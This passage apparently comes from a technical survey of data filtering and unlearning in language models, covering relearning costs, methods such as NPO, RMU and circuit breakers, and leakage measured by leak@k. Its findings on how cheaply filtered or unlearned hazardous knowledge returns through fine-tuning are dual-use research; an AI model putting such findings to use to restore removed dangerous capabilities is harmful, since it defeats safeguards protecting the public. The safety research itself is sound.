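Some facts leave no useful clues in the remaining data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching a model the identifiers of terms in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions, and testing it on 379 terms left out of the fine-tuning. For 338 of these terms, the model had shown no sign of knowing the identifier before fine-tuning, and it almost never learned to produce it. It succeeded much more often on the other 40 or so, whose identifiers it could already produce occasionally. A telephone number is similarly arbitrary, so a model is unlikely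 to infer one if the filter catches every copy. A person's profession is much easier to guess because there are fewer possibilities and each leaves traces in other facts.

A model can also infer something false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models generalise correctly from new facts and make false claims through the same mechanism, the association of concepts. A model that has picked up clues about dams and structural design might call the father an architect. That would not disclose the excluded fact, but it could still harm a real person, and a user might not be able to tell that the claim is false.

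### Learning most of a skill without its examples

A subject such as biology or programming includes skills as well as facts, and a model can learn part of a skill from related material. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on chess and Othello games, character strings that describe molecules, nested brackets, and web text. They withheld a skill by masking the loss on some or all of the relevant tokens.

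The models were compared at the same background loss, which is the average loss on everything except the withheld skill. This separates the effect of the missing training from differences in general ability.

In chess, the model reads a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next one. The withheld skill was responding to check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with immediately. About 7% of positions involve a check. In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers trained models only on games without checks, then tested them on the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move highest in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with the full training.

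This ranking leaves out illegal moves, so it doesn't show whether the models had learned which moves a check forbids. Another test showed that they had not fully learned this. It used pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models. A model that had read games with checks, but had never trained on the replies, gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because of the check, while a fully trained model gave them 2%. The first model had learned from ordinary games which moves tend to be good, but not that a check rules most of them out.

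When the researchers put the replies to check back into the loss, training on the first million tokens shifted about a third of the model's probability away from moves that ignored the check. The ranking of the legal replies did not change. The returned examples mainly taught the model when to apply what it had already learned.

The improvement was narrow, though. No piece can block a knight's check, and training on replies to such checks did not help the model in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

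### How far behind a filtered model falls

Withholding examples of a skill delays learning it, and the delay was similar for small and large models. Chess models of 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with only a tenth of the replies to check, reached the same competence only when their background loss was 0.29 to 0.49 lower. In the smallest model, removing the same number of random moves caused no delay. Discarding whole games that contained a check had 78% to 87% of the effect of removing only the replies, so the results are also relevant to filters that remove whole documents.

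To calculate the deficit, Marosi and Antal define competence, q, as the probability the model gives to legal replies, divided by the total it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. The odds are q/(1 − q). They assume that the odds for a partly trained model are a weighted average:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Here f is the fraction of the skill's training targets that the developer keeps. A model that keeps all of them has odds(1), and a model that keeps none has odds(0). Dividing by odds(1) and taking the logarithm gives the deficit:

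ln odds(f) − ln odds(1) = ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Tau (τ) is how much the rest of the training data contributes to the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. It can be calculated from the two extreme cases using τ/(1 + τ) = odds(0)/odds(1). When τ is large, leaving out the skill's examples has little effect.

In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the background loss improved from 2.8 to 1.85. Take a filter that leaves a tenth of the examples, so f = 0.1:

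- At τ = 0.15, the deficit is ln(0.25/1.15), or about −1.5. The filtered model's odds are about 22% of the unfiltered model's.
- At τ = 0.015, it is ln(0.115/1.015), or about −2.2. The filtered model's odds are about 11% of the unfiltered model's.

τ can fall even if the filtered model isn't getting worse, because a model trained on all the examples gains more from the same general progress.

These figures apply to a single position. A score pooled over many positions changes less, because results on positions that are already easy or hopeless can barely change. In chess, pooling multiplies the deficit by 0.55 to 0.67, which gives roughly −0.8 to −1.0 in the first case and −1.2 to −1.5 in the second.

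With no adjustable parameters, the formula predicted the pooled deficits of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 on this logarithmic scale. For 7-billion-parameter models that kept 30% of the training on countries' capitals, the error was 0.14. The errors were much larger for six skills from the other domains, ranging from 0.26 to 1.7. A version with fitted parameters described those skills better, so a developer would need to measure a new skill before relying on the formula.

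### What it costs to supply the missing examples

Marosi and Antal then returned the withheld examples and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed level of competence. They express this count as a percentage of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size needs to reach that level. For the most advanced version of each chess model, the upper bound on this percentage ranged from 0.10% to 0.78%.

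That count leaves out 50 preparatory steps. The optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of past gradients, and the researchers had to rebuild these before training could resume at full speed. Including those steps raises the figure to between 3.1% and 7.5%, which is a better guide to the total training required. The count without them shows how much text about the missing skill someone would have to find, because the preparatory steps used none.

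To test whether a trained network learns any new rule quickly, the researchers made a control rule by scrambling the labels of the correct moves in a fixed way. The numbers of tokens an untrained model needed to learn the real and scrambled rules differed by at most 6%. Models trained without the replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. Even 16 times 0.78% is only about 12% of the tokens an untrained model needs, so much of the saving came from a general ability to learn new rules faster. The rest came from what the models had already learned about chess.

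The researchers found a similar pattern for facts in web text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models without the loss on tokens that name a country's capital. The last saved versions of two models learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed to learn them from scratch. Versions saved earlier in training needed 11% to 22%, and the earliest ones did not reach the target. The last version needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as to learn the true list, while a model trained from scratch needed only 1.3 times as many.

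Another experiment tested a whole subject, the programming language Rust, by cutting the Rust documents in a 7-billion-parameter model's training data to 3% of their usual amount. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. The researchers then continued its training on unfiltered text. To make up half of the difference, it needed only 2.1% as many tokens as the unfiltered model had taken to get to that accuracy, and to make up nine tenths it needed 13%.

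The model also got better at writing Rust. Before the documents were restored, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 500 million tokens, 37% compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

The 2.1% is 9.4 million tokens of mixed web text, of which only about 21,000 would have been Rust. However, the filtered model had already trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust that the filter left in. Including those, it had trained on 28% as much Rust as the unfiltered model by the time it closed half the gap.

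Leftover text does not fully explain how a model regains a topic. The researchers also trained 12 smaller models, each with no documents labelled as one of three subjects (astronomy, Rust or Chinese). Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the usual amount of text on the missing subject.

This is compatible with the durability reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning in that study used only 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, while the Rust model's extra training used up to 13%.

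### Why filtering can hold a model back more and still be cheaper to undo

Rathi and Radford found that filtering held larger models back more, but that fine-tuning could bring a filtered model up to the unfiltered model's performance with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. This percentage fell as models grew. Marosi and Antal attribute both findings to models' general improvement. As a model improves, τ falls and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens, but the filtered model also has more to build on when it is trained on the missing examples.

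Progress is measured by how far a fully trained model exceeds the target level of competence, in log odds. For each additional unit, the resources needed to teach the filtered model fell about tenfold in chess and web text and about fourfold in the molecular strings.

Whether filtering becomes easier to undo as models grow also depends on whether we measure the fine-tuning text as an absolute amount or as a percentage of the pretraining text. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning is a smaller percentage of it. Glarou and Jaggi used about nine times as much pretraining text for their 1.03-billion-parameter model as for their 113-million-parameter one. Between those sizes, the amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo filtering fell by about a quarter for document filtering and rose by about 40% for token filtering, although part of that rise may come from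 a stricter filter at the largest size. As a percentage of pretraining text, the amount needed fell sharply for both.

Evidence from protein models suggests the opposite. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so a given percentage of pretraining here is about the same number of tokens at every model size.

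As in the language models, the deficit grew with model size. The unfiltered models' scores for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, while the scores of models trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both sets of scores rose by about 0.23.

When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, those with 8 and 35 million parameters had caught up by the first check. The 150-million-parameter model needed 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), the 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6, and the largest needed 14 to 24. The most expensive recovery cost less than $80. The larger models improved faster at each step, but they started further behind.

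The studies' different targets probably explain much of their disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues required each filtered model to match an unfiltered model of the same size, so the target rose as the models grew. Marosi and Antal used a fixed level of competence in the chess and capitals experiments. A larger model can reach a fixed level with less training than a smaller one and still need more training to match an unfiltered model of its own size.

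The amount of text needed may also stop increasing at the larger sizes. Each token takes 4.1 times as much computation at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Multiplying the smaller model's total computation by 4.1 gives 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the range for the larger model, so the two may have needed the same amount of text. The trend is uncertain beyond that point because there was only one training run at each size and all the models came from one family.

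### From single skills to whole subjects

A model can learn more about a missing topic from other text when the two have more in common. Rust, for example, shares many ideas and much of its notation with other programming languages. A model seems to learn less about one viral family from text about another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data, the model's performance fell mainly on those families and stayed close to normal on the rest. A model trained without a broad subject such as hazardous biology may therefore regain general laboratory skills easily but not details about particular organisms, though these experiments didn't test that directly.

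Even in the protein models, harmless data could restore part of an ability. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, and this closed 63% of the model's original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning still predicted them much better.

A developer can weaken this kind of transfer by also filtering closely related material. In a chess experiment, researchers removed the training signal from related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, and this reduced the contribution of the rest of the data by 63%. Removing random positions instead reduced it by 33% or 19%, depending on how many they removed. In real training data, the related material would often be harmless text that the developer wants to keep.

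A model can also regain a topic faster if some documents about it were missed when its training data was filtered. Chess models whose data still included 3% of the replies to check later needed a quarter as much training to learn to answer check as models whose data included none.

A low test score is a poor guide to how easily a topic will return. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of runs from a set of 207 that began with scores near the bottom of the scale. The initial score correctly predicted which run would be easier to restore in 53% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. The measure based on a fully trained model was correct in 85% of pairs, but it requires training a model on data that includes the excluded examples. A filtered model that scores near chance on WMDP could therefore be close to regaining the knowledge or far from it.

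Examples in a prompt can also let a model do some tasks in a subject that was missing from its training data, much as a supplied abstract let the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answer biology questions. *Introducing talkie* describes models trained on text from before 1931, which predates modern computers. When given examples of Python functions and 100 attempts at each problem, they solved some of the problems in a standard programming test. One solution decoded a simple letter-shift cipher and differed from the encoding function in the prompt mainly by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. This result doesn't show that the models could program in general, but it does show that a small hint can be enough when the missing step is simple.

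The results on relearning apply less well to a single private fact. The capitals experiment comes closest, but country and capital names appear together all over the web, and the researchers left those names in the text. A model has far less evidence from which to infer the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. Anyone restoring that fact by fine-tuning would already need to know it, so the greater risk is that the model infers it from the remaining documents. For a subject such as Rust or virology, the missing text is often public, and someone can train the model on it without understanding the subject.

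## Unlearning: changing a trained model so that it stops producing the topic

Filtering happens before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers the problem in a finished model. The developer could retrain without the unwanted text, but *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Unlearning instead briefly continues training the existing model, using a loss that weakens what it learned from the unwanted text, called the forget set.

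### One objective with two terms

Most methods minimise a loss of the same form, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, describe as a balance between forgetting and retaining:

L(w) = F(w) + λ · R(w)

Here w is the model's weights. F is the forgetting term, which falls as the model's behaviour on the forget set moves away from what it learned. R is the retention term, usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The non-negative number λ (lambda) sets how much retention counts. If λ is too small, the model loses other knowledge, and if it is too large, the model barely forgets.

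Researchers judge the unlearned model against one retrained from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model still answers questions about the forgotten facts. Lu and colleagues asked which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, another of TOFU's fictional authors, most clearly reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book, while the retrained model invented one called "The X-Ray of Shadows".

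A model retrained without the forgotten data can still guess correctly, and Lu and colleagues found that the probability it gave the true answer varied widely across the forgotten questions. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a method that makes every true answer as unlikely as possible will therefore make many of them too unlikely.

### Gradient ascent

The oldest of these methods reverses ordinary training. Its forgetting term is

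F = E[ log P(a | q; w) ]

where E is the average over the forget set, and P(a | q; w) is the probability that a model with weights w gives the whole answer a to question q. Lowering F makes the learned answer less likely.

A logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing the answer's probability from 1 to one in a thousand lowers F by 6.9, and reducing it further to one in a million lowers F by another 6.9. Training therefore never reaches a point where "civil engineer" is unlikely enough. The weights that produce those words also help the model write ordinary sentences, so continued training damages its language.

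Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. When they tried to make a model forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped sharply. A developer could stop training early, but the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent on 5% of the authors reduced model utility from 0.62 to zero.

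Gradient difference, which adds a retention term, kept utility at 0.56 in the same experiments, but a statistical test could still easily distinguish the resulting model from a retrained one.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to weaken the push as the answer becomes unlikely. They adapted it from preference optimization, a common way of training chat models on pairs of answers, in which the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. NPO uses only the worse answer, which here is the one to forget. It compares the current model with the original:

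r = P(a | q; w) / P(a | q; w₀)

F = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + r^β) ]

The original weights are w₀, and r is the answer's probability relative to the original model. The positive number β (beta) controls how soon the push weakens. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this one cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight then falls as follows:

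| Answer's relative probability, r | Average relative probability per token, for a 20-token answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At r = 10⁻¹⁰, r to the power 0.1 is 0.1, so the weight is 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if each token falls to about a third of its former probability. With β = 1, the weight would already be 0.02 at r = 10⁻². As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

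Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore delays collapse but does not rule it out. On the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's fictional authors, NPO with a retention term was the only method they tested that passed the forgetting test and kept most of the model's utility.

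Increasing the weight of the retention term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and utility. The researchers suspect that the retention term preserves the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives well-formed but wrong answers, as a retrained model would. Increasing the weight further, to 5, made forgetting worse.

NPO can still make the model answer questions about the forgotten people with meaningless text. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) asked an NPO-trained model for the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and the reply began "bHs she San's his el friend". NPO makes the original answer, "civil engineer", unlikely but doesn't train the model to give a different one, so the probability can move to meaningless text.

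### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues traced two weaknesses of NPO to its comparison with the original model. Since r starts at 1 for every answer, NPO acts like gradient ascent early in training, when much of the damage can occur. It also keeps suppressing answers that the original model barely knew, and does too little to those the model had memorised well. After NPO was used to unlearn 5% of the authors, forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers but 0.58 for the shorter half, so short answers, such as the one about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, are harder to remove.

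Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and uses the answer's typical probability per token:

p = P(a | q; w)^(1/|a|)

F = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + p^β) ]

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The weight on the gradient becomes

weight = (1/|a|) · 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

For a well-memorised answer, p is close to 1 and the weight is close to 1/|a|. A five-token answer therefore starts with a weight of about 0.2 and a 20-token answer with about 0.05, so training works on short answers first.

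On the 5% task, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forget quality and 0.58 for utility, compared with 0.79 and 0.57 for NPO. Both forget quality scores are p-values far too high for the test to distinguish the models from a retrained one, so the difference between them is less meaningful than it looks.

### Rewarding a substitute answer

Mekala and colleagues gave the model something to say instead. Their method, AltPO, goes back to pairs of answers, using the true answer as the worse one and a plausible false answer as the better one:

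F = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (r_true / r_sub)^β) ]

Here r_true and r_sub are the probabilities of the true and substitute answers, relative to their probabilities under the original model. The loss falls when the true answer becomes less likely or the substitute becomes more likely.

The model writes its own substitute answers before unlearning begins. When asked about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, it wrote five substitutes, in which her father was a florist, a chef (twice), a dentist and an audiologist. After training, the model replied that he was a well-known actor, a profession that appeared in none of the five. This suggests that the model had learned to produce a plausible job rather than just memorising a new fact.

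On the 10% task, forget quality was 0.06 with one substitute answer per question, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. Training on the substitutes without also lowering the probability of the true answers left forget quality near zero.

The researchers also added a score that TOFU lacks. They had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer about a forgotten author made sense and fitted the question. These are their results for forgetting 10% of the authors with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

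| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Gradient difference | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| NPO with retention | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
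| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO scores well on both of TOFU's measures, yet four fifths of the model's answers about the forgotten authors were nonsensical or did not fit the question. TOFU does not detect this because neither measure assesses what the model writes about those authors. Nonsensical answers can also harm privacy, since they show a user that someone has removed information about a forgotten author such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

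AltPO's answers are fluent but false. This is harmless when the subject is a fictional author, but using AltPO on a real person would train the model to make up facts about them. Mekala and colleagues suggest a later step that filters out low-confidence answers. AltPO also needs the forget set as questions and answers, so it would have to be adapted for a book or a collection of web pages.

### Training the model to say it does not know

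Another way to avoid both nonsense and invention is to teach the model to decline. Maini and colleagues included this method in their TOFU experiments. It replaces each answer in the forget set with a phrase such as "I don't know" and then trains in the ordinary way:

F = −E[ log P(a_idk | q; w) ]

where a_idk is the new reply. The true answer does not appear in this formula. It becomes less likely after the training questions only because the refusal takes its place, and nothing in the loss discourages it elsewhere. A version based on preference optimization adds that pressure by using the refusal as the substitute in AltPO's formula.

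Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to decline in either way also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. The preference version can also produce gibberish. When Mekala and colleagues asked such a model about another fictional author, whose father was a paramedic, it replied "hh alloof. hopefully." They argue that a stock refusal is so unlike the model's normal answers that training has to change the weights drastically.

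Unlearning methods that train a model to refuse usually score poorly on forget quality, because the metric compares them with a model retrained without the data, which would normally guess rather than decline. A low score therefore doesn't mean that they leak more. A clear refusal may be the best outcome for a company that only wants its assistant to withhold a fact, but it is less suitable for a person who wants to leave no trace in the model.

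### Pushing hidden states in a random direction

The methods so far change how likely particular answers are. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the hidden states from which the model computes its answers. Li and colleagues developed it together with the WMDP benchmark, for removing hazardous knowledge. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives its forgetting target as a random vector of fixed length, so the two terms are

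F = E‖h(x; w) − c·u‖²

R = E‖h(x; w) − h(x; w₀)‖²

The text x comes from the forget set in F and from the retain set in R. The vector h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, and the positive number c sets how far to push. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The first term pushes the hidden states for all text about the topic toward the same meaningless vector, so the later layers receive little they can use. The second term keeps the hidden states for other text where they were.

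Li and colleagues measured the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory. The forget set consists of documents, so the developer does not need to write questions. An early version of the method used a more meaningful direction, the hidden state for a prompt describing a novice in the subject minus the hidden state for a prompt describing an expert.

The choice of direction can have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness. The models still unlearned hazardous material and also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The vector's length matters too. Adaptive RMU sets it in proportion to the length of the original hidden state instead of using one fixed value for all text.

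Choosing the retain set is difficult. Li and colleagues prepared harmless texts on biology and computer security to protect those subjects, but RMU's early version worked better with general Wikipedia text, because texts close to the forget set risked teaching the model the unwanted knowledge again. The retention term therefore does little to protect harmless biology, the knowledge most at risk. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing hidden states without regard to which features belong to the topic, and proposes a more selective version.

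### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found a random target unnecessary. They only require the new hidden state to have nothing in common with the old one:

F = E[ max(0, cos(h(x; w), h(x; w₀))) ]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine starts at 1, because the new and original models are identical when training begins, and the loss reaches zero once the vectors are at right angles. The developer no longer has to tune the length c.

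During training, the weight on the forgetting term falls steadily to half its starting value, while the weight on the retention term rises from zero to the same level. The model therefore changes quickly at first, and later steps do more to preserve its other abilities.

Zou and colleagues applied this to harmful answers in general. The training reduced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 57.8% to 4.9%, and its conversation score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compliance fell from 12.4% to 1.2%.

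They argue that the method needs examples only of the outputs to prevent, not of every question that might lead to them. If that holds for single facts, it would help with the indirect question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, since it has the same answer as the direct one. They suggest using circuit breaking for private information, but these results are for harmful requests, which share many features that a single profession lacks.

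### Forgetting too much and too little

Unlearning damages nearby knowledge more than distant knowledge. Fan and colleagues made a model forget 10 of TOFU's 200 authors and then compared its answers on other subjects with the correct ones. They used ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order:

| Method | The other fictional authors | Real authors | World facts |
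|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Retrained without the 10 authors | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

NPO hardly affected the scores for real authors or world facts, but it halved the score for the 190 fictional authors it was not meant to affect. This is probably because those authors resemble the forgotten ones and the model learned about all of them in the same round of fine-tuning. Model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 because some of its other component scores rose, so a developer who looked only at utility would miss most of the damage.

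Forgetting can also be too narrow. The model with altered weights still correctly answered the indirect question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The formulas for gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO contain only the questions in the forget set, so training with them changes the answer to a differently worded question only to the extent that the model uses the same weights to answer it. A developer can add indirect questions to the forget set but can't anticipate all of them.

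Unlearning can also remove a text's wording more thoroughly than its facts. MUSE, a benchmark for copyrighted text, tests separately whether a model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the contents. On news articles, NPO reduced the word-for-word score from 58.3 to 2.5 out of 100, far below the 20.8 of a retrained model. The score for questions about the articles fell only from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3. SimNPO lowered it further, to 44.8, but still left much of the content in place. Either method might stop a model from reproducing a newspaper's sentences, but neither would reliably stop it from paraphrasing them.

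### What multiple-choice scores miss

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on WMDP's biology questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two of the researchers had also worked on SimNPO. The team trained the model with each method for 125 steps, with four passages per step, and then tested the results in two ways. The usual test checks which of the four options has the highest probability. The other has the model write its answer.

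On a multiple-choice question about a risk of obtaining virus particles, the models trained with NPO and RMU both picked the same wrong option, which counts as successful forgetting. When they had to write an answer, both behaved unlike a model that simply did not know. The NPO model repeated "@nate" over and over, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

The two models chose wrong answers for different reasons. NPO pushed the scores of all four option letters close to zero, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary, and the NPO model's highest-scoring tokens were meaningless. RMU left the letters' scores at about their normal size but changed their order.

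Multiple-choice tests of general ability also missed some of the damage. Fan and colleagues added two tests that require written answers: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. NPO and RMU had similar averages on three multiple-choice tests, but NPO did much worse on the two written ones. One of the multiple-choice tests, MMLU, did show some of the damage, with NPO scoring 46% and RMU 60%, while both were close to chance on WMDP, at 28% and 27%.

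Multiple-choice scores can understate how well refusal training works, because a model that has learned to decline may still rank the correct option highest when it has to choose a letter. Refusal methods therefore looked weak on the standard multiple-choice test, but their results varied much more when the model wrote its own answer. The version based on preference optimization did best, and the model trained with it kept nearly all of its ability on the two writing tests.

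On average across both kinds of test, methods that change hidden states best balanced forgetting and utility, followed by refusal training and then by methods such as NPO. RMU was the strongest method that changes hidden states, and SimNPO was the strongest of the NPO-like methods. In the written test, a second model checks whether each reply implies the correct answer, so gibberish counts as forgetting, which affects this ranking. The prompts also still listed the four options and included two examples of the expected format, so the test is quite different from an ordinary conversation.

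### Methods from 2026

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from tuning. When the same Llama 2 model was trained to forget 5% of TOFU's authors, NPO's forget quality was 0.79 in the SimNPO study and 0.24 in the AltPO study. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, found that small changes to the settings could cause large swings in results, and that good settings for one model or dataset often failed on another. The training loss was a poor guide because it kept improving after the balance between forgetting and retention had begun to worsen.

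They measure that balance with a single score:

D = 100 · √(f² + (1 − k)²)

where f is how well the model still reproduces the forget set and k is how well it reproduces the retain set, both from 0 to 1. A perfect result scores 0. Their method takes the original model and two unlearned versions, averages their weights in different proportions, and keeps the mixture with the lowest score. The original contributes intact general knowledge, and the others contribute forgetting.

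This is faster than repeated training because testing a mixture takes little time. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one NPO run took about 31 minutes, while checking a model on one measure took about seven seconds. The search for good settings became 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient, and the final models were better.

Lu and colleagues changed the objective. They compared two replies to the question about Edward Patrick Sullivan's father: a book title that the retrained model invented, and the word "keen" repeated by a collapsed model. The original model gave the repetition a lower log probability (−1.50, compared with −1.00 for the title), so an objective that rewards unlikely text scores the gibberish higher.

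Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, trains a small classifier to estimate whose data a reply came from. The classifier scored the invented title 0.006 for Sullivan's data and the gibberish 0.28, and DareU favours the lower score, so it prefers the sensible reply. It then uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each reply, to lower the classifier's score on questions about the forgotten person. A penalty keeps replies about everyone else close to the originals. Lu and colleagues report a better balance of forgetting and utility than earlier methods. The classifier needs training text labelled by owner, so the method suits a company that fine-tunes a model on data from known contributors, but such labels would be hard to obtain for web text.

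In *KUDA*, a method that works on hidden states, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose more carefully where to intervene. They first disturb the model's input, then restore one component at a time to find which layers do most to bring back the correct answer. They then train those layers to move the topic's hidden states away from their original positions. Before applying each update, they remove most of the part that would change how the model processes the retain set.

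This differs from setting λ, which only trades one goal against the other when the two call for opposite changes. Fang and colleagues report that KUDA removes nearly all of the target knowledge and reduces general ability by 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP. They designed it to act on stored knowledge because, they argue, methods that target the model's responses leave that knowledge in the weights, and suitable prompts can easily bring it back.

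## What still leaks after unlearning

Researchers usually test unlearning by asking a plain question once and checking only the model's most probable answer. The excluded fact often comes back when users repeat the question, reword it or approach the subject through related ones, or when someone with a copy of the weights alters the model. A leak that takes only a second try will happen by accident sooner or later, whereas one that requires new training will usually happen only when someone sets out to cause it.

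### Asking the same question again

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leak@k* that unlearning benchmarks miss facts that a model reveals in only a few of its answers, because the benchmarks almost always use greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Chat products commonly draw each token at random instead, using the probabilities that the model computes, within limits that the operator sets. The temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to come up, and top-p restricts the draw to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

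Small chances of a leak add up over many answers. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of revealing what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is about 63%. A popular assistant can give 100 such answers to 100 different users, so a leak can happen without anyone trying to cause one.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the effect with leak@k:

leak@k = E[ max(S₁, S₂, … S_k) ]

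Here leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers to the same question, averaged over the questions in the forget set. The score S runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an answer reveals. On TOFU, S is 1 if the answer implies the true one and 0 otherwise, so leak@k is the average chance of at least one leak in k answers. With a graded score, such as the share of the correct words that appear in the answer, leak@k is not a probability.

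Even with a yes-or-no score, the metric differs from the 63% calculation because some questions leak more easily than others. After NPO, a single answer leaked 20.6% of the time. If every question had that same chance, at least one of eight answers would leak 84% of the time (1 − 0.794⁸), but the measured figure was 48%. The model must have leaked some facts often and others hardly ever, and sampling more answers adds little in either case.

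To estimate leak@k, the researchers drew 200 answers per question and counted the leaks, c. The estimate is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain at least one leak:

1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two leaks among 200 answers, the estimate for 64 answers is 54%.

These are the results for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had to forget 20 TOFU authors, with temperature and top-p both at 1:

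| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
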